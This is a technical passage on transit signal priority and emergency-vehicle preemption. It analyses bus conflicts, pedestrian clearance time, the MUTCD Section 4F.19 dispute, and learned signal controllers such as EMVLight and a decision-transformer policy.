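Buses on crossing streets can request a green light at the same time. The rule-based controller in Adam and Schmidtner's comparison serves the one that will arrive first. Suppose a bus with 15 people will arrive just before one with 40, and whichever goes second loses 20 seconds. Serving the first arrival causes 800 person-seconds of delay, compared with 300 if the fuller bus goes first.

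A controller can choose the better order for serving buses only if it has their passenger numbers. OCC-MP and Transit-MP use these numbers, so they tend to favour the fuller bus. Adam and Schmidtner's learned policy receives the distance to the two nearest buses in each lane, but not their passenger numbers or how late they are.

If a controller always favours the fuller bus, passengers on a quiet route could have to wait at every busy junction. Qin and Zhang address this by aiming to reduce both the total delay and the longest delay of any priority vehicle. A city could also favour the bus running further behind schedule, or alternate between routes.

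Competing requests for priority are uncommon in ordinary traffic data, so a learned controller has few examples to learn from. Buses made up only 0.35% of vehicles in Adam and Schmidtner's original scenarios. For training, they added four bus routes to each simulation, each with a bus every 5 to 15 minutes. They also cite a 2025 design by Zhou and colleagues that uses constrained learning to handle competing requests.

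### Late buses and bunching

On frequent routes, giving every bus the same priority doesn't fix uneven service. A late bus has more passengers to pick up at each stop, so it falls further behind while the next bus catches up. Suppose buses should come every 10 minutes, but one arrives 14 minutes after the bus in front and the next follows 6 minutes later. If passengers arrive at the stop evenly, their average wait is

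(14² + 6²) ÷ (2 × 20) = 5.8 minutes

Suppose buses arrive at a stop with alternating gaps of 14 and 6 minutes. Passengers who turn up at random wait 5.8 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes if the gaps were even. Priority that saves every bus one minute leaves the gaps unchanged. If priority saves only the late bus a minute, the gaps become 13 and 7 minutes and the average wait falls to 5.45 minutes. People waiting at the stop then save about 20 seconds on average, in addition to the minute saved by passengers already on the late bus.

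Qin and Zhang cite Anderson and Daganzo, who found in models and simulations that conditional priority made frequent buses more reliable and outperformed ordinary priority. Conditional priority also interrupts other traffic less often. Kwesiga and colleagues gave priority to every bus in their tests, but note that engineers could easily restrict it to late or full buses.

A reward that counts only bus delay does not encourage even spacing between buses, because a minute saved on an early bus counts as much as one saved on a late bus. Some designers therefore include the gaps between buses in the objective, as Hu and colleagues did in 2023 and Long and Chung did in 2025 for several junctions at once.

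### Who pays for priority

Giving a bus priority mainly delays side-street drivers and the people crossing the bus's street, who usually cross during the side street's green. People crossing the side street benefit from the bus's longer green.

Occasionally extending a green light for a bus delays pedestrians little, but frequent buses can lengthen almost every cycle. With an effective walk time of 11 seconds, extending every 90-second cycle to 100 seconds raises the average pedestrian wait from 35 seconds to 40. Skipping a pedestrian phase delays them far more. Some of these pedestrians are bus passengers, who may miss their bus while they wait to cross to the stop.

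Neither Georgia Tech study measured pedestrian delay, nor did Adam and Schmidtner, Tan and colleagues, or Sun and colleagues. The second Georgia Tech study leaves pedestrians to future work, as do Tan and colleagues, who also leave out cyclists. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues reported pedestrian waits in Melbourne but didn't test a separate priority function.

Leaving out pedestrians also makes priority look easier than it is. The Amsterdam controllers can change phase every 10 seconds, which is too soon for a 42-foot crossing. If they had to serve pedestrians, the controllers would have to hold some phases longer, and buses would probably gain less.

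A separate bus policy needs the same fixed limits as the general policy. Otherwise, people on the crossing would lose those protections whenever the bus policy took control. If a city sets a maximum wait for pedestrians, its engineers also have to decide whether a bus request may extend it. Enforcing the limit even when a bus requests priority would prevent a series of requests from keeping a crossing red indefinitely, but a full bus would occasionally have to wait while one person crosses.

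## Preemption for emergency vehicles

Preemption for a fire engine or an ambulance, unlike bus priority, does not have to leave people enough time to finish crossing. It also overrides the learned policy until the call ends, when the policy resumes control of a junction with unusual queues.

### A call from detection to recovery

Suppose a fire engine approaches a junction on the north–south street at 40 mph, or about 18 metres per second. East–west traffic has green, and people are crossing the 60-foot north–south street alongside it. Six cars are queuing in the fire engine's lane. The call then has five steps:

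1. Detection: equipment at the junction picks up a light or radio signal from the fire engine. Su, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, give a range of 150 to 300 metres for optical detectors and 500 to 1,000 metres for radio.
2. Ending the current phase: the controller stops the walk signal and the east–west green, then runs the yellow and the all-red. For railway preemption, TxDOT's *Section 7* calls this step the right-of-way transfer, and includes the minimum green and the pedestrian clearance time in it.
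3. Clearing the queue: the north–south street gets its green before the fire engine arrives, so that the waiting cars can move out of its way.
4. Holding the green: the signal stays green until a detector or a message from the fire engine shows that it has passed.
5. Recovery: the controller runs another yellow and all-red and returns to normal operation.

Steps 2 and 3 determine how early the signal needs to detect the fire engine. The yellow and all-red take 5 seconds, and six cars need about 12 seconds to move off at 2 seconds each. If the controller cuts the pedestrians' time short, it needs these 17 seconds and has to detect the fire engine about 300 metres away. Someone who has just stepped off needs 17 seconds to cross 60 feet at 3.5 feet per second. The yellow and all-red can run during the last 5 of those seconds, so letting that person finish adds 12 seconds. The controller then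 needs 29 seconds, or about 520 metres. An optical detector can't give that much warning, but a radio often can.

The ban on shortening the yellow also covers any all-red that follows it, with one exception in the text that Wisconsin DOT publishes. If the fire engine's own street has just turned yellow, the signal may return to green when the yellow ends, without an all-red. The manual forbids this during preemption and on the way out of it.

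### What the saved seconds are worth

Cities that install preemption often report that emergency vehicles make faster trips and are involved in fewer crashes. Preemption is likely to have some benefit, but its size is uncertain because most of these reports only compare the years before and after installation. Such crashes are rare at any one junction, so the number can fall by chance, and response times also depend on staffing and station locations.

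The evidence on how much time matters to patients is better. Su and colleagues cite research in which each minute of delay before defibrillation cut the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 7% to 10%, and a finding that responses longer than 8 minutes nearly doubled the odds of death in life-threatening cases. In New York City, the fire department's average response time rose from just over 4 minutes in 2014 to more than 7 in 2024. None of these figures measures the effect of preemption.

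Preemption also delays other people. According to another study that Su and colleagues cite, each poorly coordinated call adds 18 to 32 seconds of delay per vehicle on the cross street.

### People already on the crossing

Suppose the call arrives when a pedestrian has been crossing the 60-foot street for 5 seconds. At 3.5 feet per second, the pedestrian has covered 17.5 feet and needs another 12 seconds to reach the far kerb. If the controller drops the rest of the clearance time, only the yellow and all-red remain, and the north–south street turns green 5 seconds later. By then the pedestrian has covered 35 feet and has 25 feet to go, about two traffic lanes. Someone walking at 2.5 feet per second would have 35 feet to go.

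Preemption can endanger pedestrians sooner during an exclusive pedestrian phase, because all vehicles already have a red light and no yellow is needed before the waiting vehicles get a green.

The queuing cars move first, because the early green is meant to clear them. The NCUTCD raised this problem in *Shortening or omitting a pedestrian change interval when transitioning into preemption* (2013). Emergency crews train to watch for people who are still crossing, but other drivers may not know that a fire engine has changed the signal. They see an ordinary green and assume the crossing is clear. The committee saw a particular risk to people who walk slowly, deaf people who may not hear the siren, and blind people who can't see the signal change or tell where the vehicle is.

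### The dispute over Section 4F.19

The 2009 edition of the manual let any preemption call shorten or omit both the walk interval and the pedestrian change interval. In June 2013, the NCUTCD recommended allowing the change interval to be shortened or omitted only for trains and for boats at movable bridges. It argued that a train or a boat can't stop or steer away in time, whereas a fire engine usually can. Any call could still shorten or omit the walk interval, since someone who hasn't stepped off the kerb is still safe.

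FHWA proposed the same restriction in December 2020. Supporters agreed that the existing rule endangered people on the crossing. Opponents said the extra delay would make emergency preemption much less effective or even useless, especially in congestion. Some commenters wanted FHWA to extend the restriction to preemption for trains and boats.

FHWA dropped the proposal in its final rule, *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023), citing "insufficient data on the magnitude of these potential issues". It did not conclude that emergency delay outweighs the danger to pedestrians. The new edition therefore kept the old permission, now in Section 4F.19.

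The committee has since tried again with proposal 24A-PED-02. Its council approved the proposal, according to a traffic engineer's September 2025 email in the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Summary* of public comments. The restriction also appears in the version of Section 4F.19 printed in the NCUTCD's *Removal of "Shall Be Permitted" / "Shall Not Be Permitted"* (2025), which the council approved in June 2025. Under that text, any call may shorten a walk interval that has begun, or skip the walk and change intervals together if the walk hasn't begun. Only a boat or rail call may shorten or omit the change interval after people have started to cross.

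None of this is binding yet, because only FHWA can change the manual, through federal rulemaking. The current edition is still the *11th Edition of the MUTCD with Revision 1, December 2025* (2025). According to the rule that introduced Revision 1, *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), it made no substantive changes, so an emergency call may still cut the crossing time. By law, FHWA must update the manual every four years, which gives the committee another opportunity.

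If the 60-foot crossing gets a 7-second walk interval and 17 seconds of clearance in every 90-second cycle, the restriction would delay an emergency vehicle's green by 12 seconds when the call comes during the walk interval. The delay would be shorter for a call during the clearance time, and a call at any other time would not be delayed. If calls arrive evenly over the cycle, the average delay would be roughly 1.8 seconds per junction, or 18 seconds over a route with ten such signals.

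At the survival rates above, an 18-second delay would cut a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by 2% to 3%. But this assumes that every second the green is postponed delays the vehicle. With radio detection at 520 metres or more, the controller in the earlier example could finish the clearance time and still empty the queue before the fire engine arrived. Earlier detection would resolve much of the conflict, although a vehicle that turns onto the street close to the junction would still arrive with little warning.

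Earlier detection could also help with trains. California's previous manual required signals to end any walk or clearance interval immediately when a railway call began. A proposal described by Caltrans (2022) would have allowed those intervals where engineers had set aside enough time before the train arrived.

### EMVLight and joint routing

Ordinary preemption handles one junction at a time, as the vehicle reaches it. EMVLight, a 2021 system of learned controllers, chooses the vehicle's route and the signals together. Haoran Su led both that work and the 2026 study above.

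Each junction keeps an estimate of how long the emergency vehicle would take from there to its destination. The estimate follows a simple rule:

time from i = lowest value of (time on the road from i to j + time from j)

Here j stands for each neighbouring junction in turn. Suppose the road to junction B takes 20 seconds and the rest of the trip from B takes 60, while the road to C takes 30 and the rest takes 45. The vehicle should go through C, because that route takes 75 seconds and the route through B takes 80. If the signals then clear a queue and the road to B takes only 12 seconds, the route through B becomes faster, at 72 seconds. The junctions keep updating their estimates as traffic changes, so the route can change while the vehicle is moving.

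The reward depends on where the emergency vehicle is. The controller at the junction it is approaching receives a fixed penalty at every step until the vehicle has passed. At the junction after that, the reward penalises pressure and the number of vehicles on the road the emergency vehicle is about to enter. All other junctions use the ordinary pressure reward.

In simulation, EMVLight cut emergency vehicles' travel time by up to 42.6%. Its reward doesn't account for pedestrians at any junction, and at the junction the emergency vehicle is approaching, it leaves out all other road users too. Without fixed rules to protect pedestrians' crossing time, a controller trained on this reward would have an incentive to shorten it.

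VLMLight, a 2025 system that uses language models to handle emergency cases, needs the same fixed limits as a learned policy, because a language model can also choose a phase too early. It reportedly shortened emergency vehicles' waits, but that result doesn't show how pedestrians were affected.

### A policy with an urgency setting

Su and colleagues trained a different kind of policy, a decision transformer, which is a neural network that learns from stored simulation runs instead of by trial and error. Each stored step contains the traffic state, the phases chosen and the total reward still to come in that run. From these records, the network learns which phases tend to accompany high or low totals. A dispatcher then sets a target total, and the network picks the phases that go with it. A higher target gives the emergency vehicle a faster trip but delays others more.

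The training data consisted of 5,000 runs. In 70% of them, the signals always switched to green for the emergency vehicle. In the rest, the signals made random choices or followed the same rule with some random choices mixed in. This variety shortened trips, which averaged 118.5 seconds with a network trained only on the rule and 88.6 seconds with one trained on the mixture.

The reward gives 1 point for each metre the emergency vehicle moves, plus a bonus when it arrives, and subtracts 0.01 points for each queuing vehicle. At full speed, the emergency vehicle covers 75 metres in a 5-second step, which offsets the penalty for 7,500 queuing vehicles. The emergency vehicle therefore has almost absolute priority.

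The table shows average results on a simulated grid of 16 junctions.

| Controller | Emergency trip | Emergency stops | Delay per other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan with preemption phases | 142.3 s | 4.2 | 12.4 s |
| Immediate green at every junction | 98.7 s | 1.8 | 18.6 s |
| Max-pressure | 118.7 s | 3.1 | 11.9 s |
| Learned by trial and error (PPO) | 95.2 s | 1.6 | 13.8 s |
| Decision transformer | 88.6 s | 1.2 | 11.3 s |

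The headline reduction of 37.7% is relative to the fixed-time plan, the slowest method. The immediate green is a tougher comparison and closer to a simple override. Compared with the immediate green, the decision transformer saved the emergency vehicle 10 seconds and cut other vehicles' delay by 39%, because it turned signals green 10 to 15 seconds before the vehicle arrived and gave queues time to clear. Its advantage over max-pressure in other vehicles' delay was small enough to be due to chance.

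At the most urgent setting in the main test, the emergency vehicle's trip took 72.4 seconds and each other vehicle lost 16.8 seconds. At the least urgent setting, the trip took 138.2 seconds and each other vehicle lost 5.4 seconds. A dispatcher could therefore use the same policy for a cardiac arrest and a minor injury by changing the urgency setting, without retraining.

The travel times can't be right as described. Su and colleagues put the average route at six 300-metre blocks and the top speed at 15 metres per second, so an average trip should take at least 120 seconds. Most of the controllers average less than that. The researchers point to variation in route length, but that can't bring the average below 120 seconds. The controllers' ranking may still hold because they all ran in the same simulator.

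The simulation does not include pedestrians in the state, phases or reward. It also has no yellow or all-red intervals, so the lights change instantly. On a real street, a green requested 10 to 15 seconds before the emergency vehicle arrives could come too late, because someone who has just stepped onto a 60-foot crossing needs 17 seconds to cross. A policy trained with proper clearance times might learn to switch earlier, but the gains would probably be smaller.

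Learning from stored runs is meant to avoid the danger of trial and error with real ambulances. In these studies it was no safer than EMVLight's training, which also took place in a simulator, where no patient was at risk. The advantage would matter if a city trained a policy on records from its own streets, which none of these studies did.

### Learned response or fixed override

A city can let the learned policy respond to emergency vehicles, or it can use a fixed override that takes control when a preemption call arrives. The override's main strength is that it doesn't weigh the call against anything else, whereas a learned policy whose reward has several terms weighs emergency vehicles against everyone else. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a learned controller with an emergency term in its objective. Removing the term made the controller respond to emergencies much worse, and changing the weights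 changed the balance between emergency response, queues and waiting times.

An override can guarantee an ambulance a green light, but the cars ahead of it can't move if traffic has backed up from the next junction. A policy that observes several junctions can start to clear them earlier, which explains much of the decision transformer's advantage over the immediate green.

The drawback is that a learned policy may behave poorly in situations that were rare or missing in its training. The decision transformer worked well in some of these. Su and colleagues trained it on medium traffic, and in traffic three times as heavy it still cut emergency trips by 37% compared with the fixed-time plan, but it occasionally caused gridlock further along the route. It also produced incoherent phase sequences in about 2% of runs at the most urgent setting in the table's test, and in 8% at an even higher setting.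 A dispatcher would use those settings for the most serious calls, and failing on one call in 50 is far too often for a safety service.

*Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations* (2026) uses a trained model only to decide when to trigger preemption at each of several junctions ahead. The model uses the vehicle's location, detector data and the current signal state. It learned to predict the best trigger time from simulated examples, without reinforcement learning. In simulation, emergency vehicles' travel times were close to the best possible, with little effect on conflicting traffic. The stated goals don't include pedestrian delay, but because the model chooses only when to call preemption, ordinary preemption logic can still handle the clearance times.

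A city could let the learned policy prepare for an emergency vehicle early, with an override that takes over at a fixed deadline. In the fire engine example, the signal needs 29 seconds to let people finish crossing and to clear the queue, and radio detection at 1,000 metres gives 56 seconds' warning. The policy could use the first 27 seconds to pick a convenient moment to switch, such as the end of a pedestrian phase. If it hadn't switched by then, the override would take over. The policy and the override would send their requests through the same safety layer, so neither could cut the yellow, the all-red or, if the city chooses to protect it, the pedestrian clearance time.

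### Recovery after the call

After the fire engine passes, the other street has a longer queue than usual. Suppose vehicles arrive there at 0.29 per second, half the peak flow in the Manchester example, and the call added 45 seconds to their red light. About 13 extra vehicles are then waiting. If the two lanes together release one vehicle per second, and the street normally has 3 seconds more green per cycle than it needs, the extra queue takes five cycles to clear. With a 90-second cycle, a call of less than a minute disrupts traffic for seven and a half minutes after it ends.

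A learned controller could recover from preemption faster than a fixed plan, because it can immediately give the delayed street more green. As with bus overrides, its training needs to include enough preemption calls, because three 45-second calls a day occupy a junction for only about 0.16% of the time. Designers also need to record the phase that the signal actually ran during each call, so that training doesn't reward or penalize the policy for a phase set by the override.

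Recovery after preemption also affects pedestrians. Suppose someone presses the button and gets a walk signal, but a preemption call ends it after one second, before they step off the curb. If the controller deleted the request when the walk signal came on, this person is left waiting with no active request. The controller should restore the request automatically. If the city has a maximum wait for pedestrians, time during the call should count toward it. An emergency may push someone past the limit, but their crossing should then be among the first phases served.

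### Competing calls and false calls

When two emergency vehicles approach on crossing streets, their rank often doesn't settle which should go first, because fire engines and ambulances share a rank in the manual's recommended order. Serving the first to arrive works if their arrival times are far enough apart. If a fire engine clears the junction after 12 seconds and the signal change takes 5, an ambulance on the other street gets its green at 17 seconds. An ambulance due at 18 seconds wouldn't have to stop, but one due at 13 would wait 4 seconds.

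In this case, the controller should not start a walk signal alongside the fire engine's green, because people would need 17 seconds to cross a 60-foot street and the second call would arrive before they finished. Crews also need to know which of them has the green. The manual lets cities install a light that shows when an emergency vehicle controls the signal, so that a second crew can see it should slow down.

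Su and colleagues' simulator follows one emergency vehicle at a time, so their results don't show how the policy would handle two. Their urgency setting could help a dispatcher rank two calls, but the policy would first need training on cases with two vehicles.

If a bus has requested priority when an emergency call arrives, the signal drops that request, because emergency vehicles rank above buses. Once preemption ends, the signal should check whether the bus still needs priority, since the bus may have passed the intersection or fallen further behind schedule.

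False preemption requests can come from a faulty detector, a crew that isn't on an emergency, or someone who forges a request. Cities can require each request to carry proof that it comes from an authorised vehicle, and can compare the vehicle's position with the dispatch centre's records. A limit on how long a request can hold the green reduces the disruption from a transmitter that never switches off. A log of every request helps staff find junctions that receive too many requests.

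These checks also apply to a learned policy that takes emergency requests as part of its state, because a false request can distort the policy's decisions just as it can trigger an override. The harm also depends on how the Section 4F.19 dispute is resolved. If the signal always lets people finish crossing, a false request mainly causes delay. Under the present rule, it can also turn the light green for traffic while someone is still in the road.
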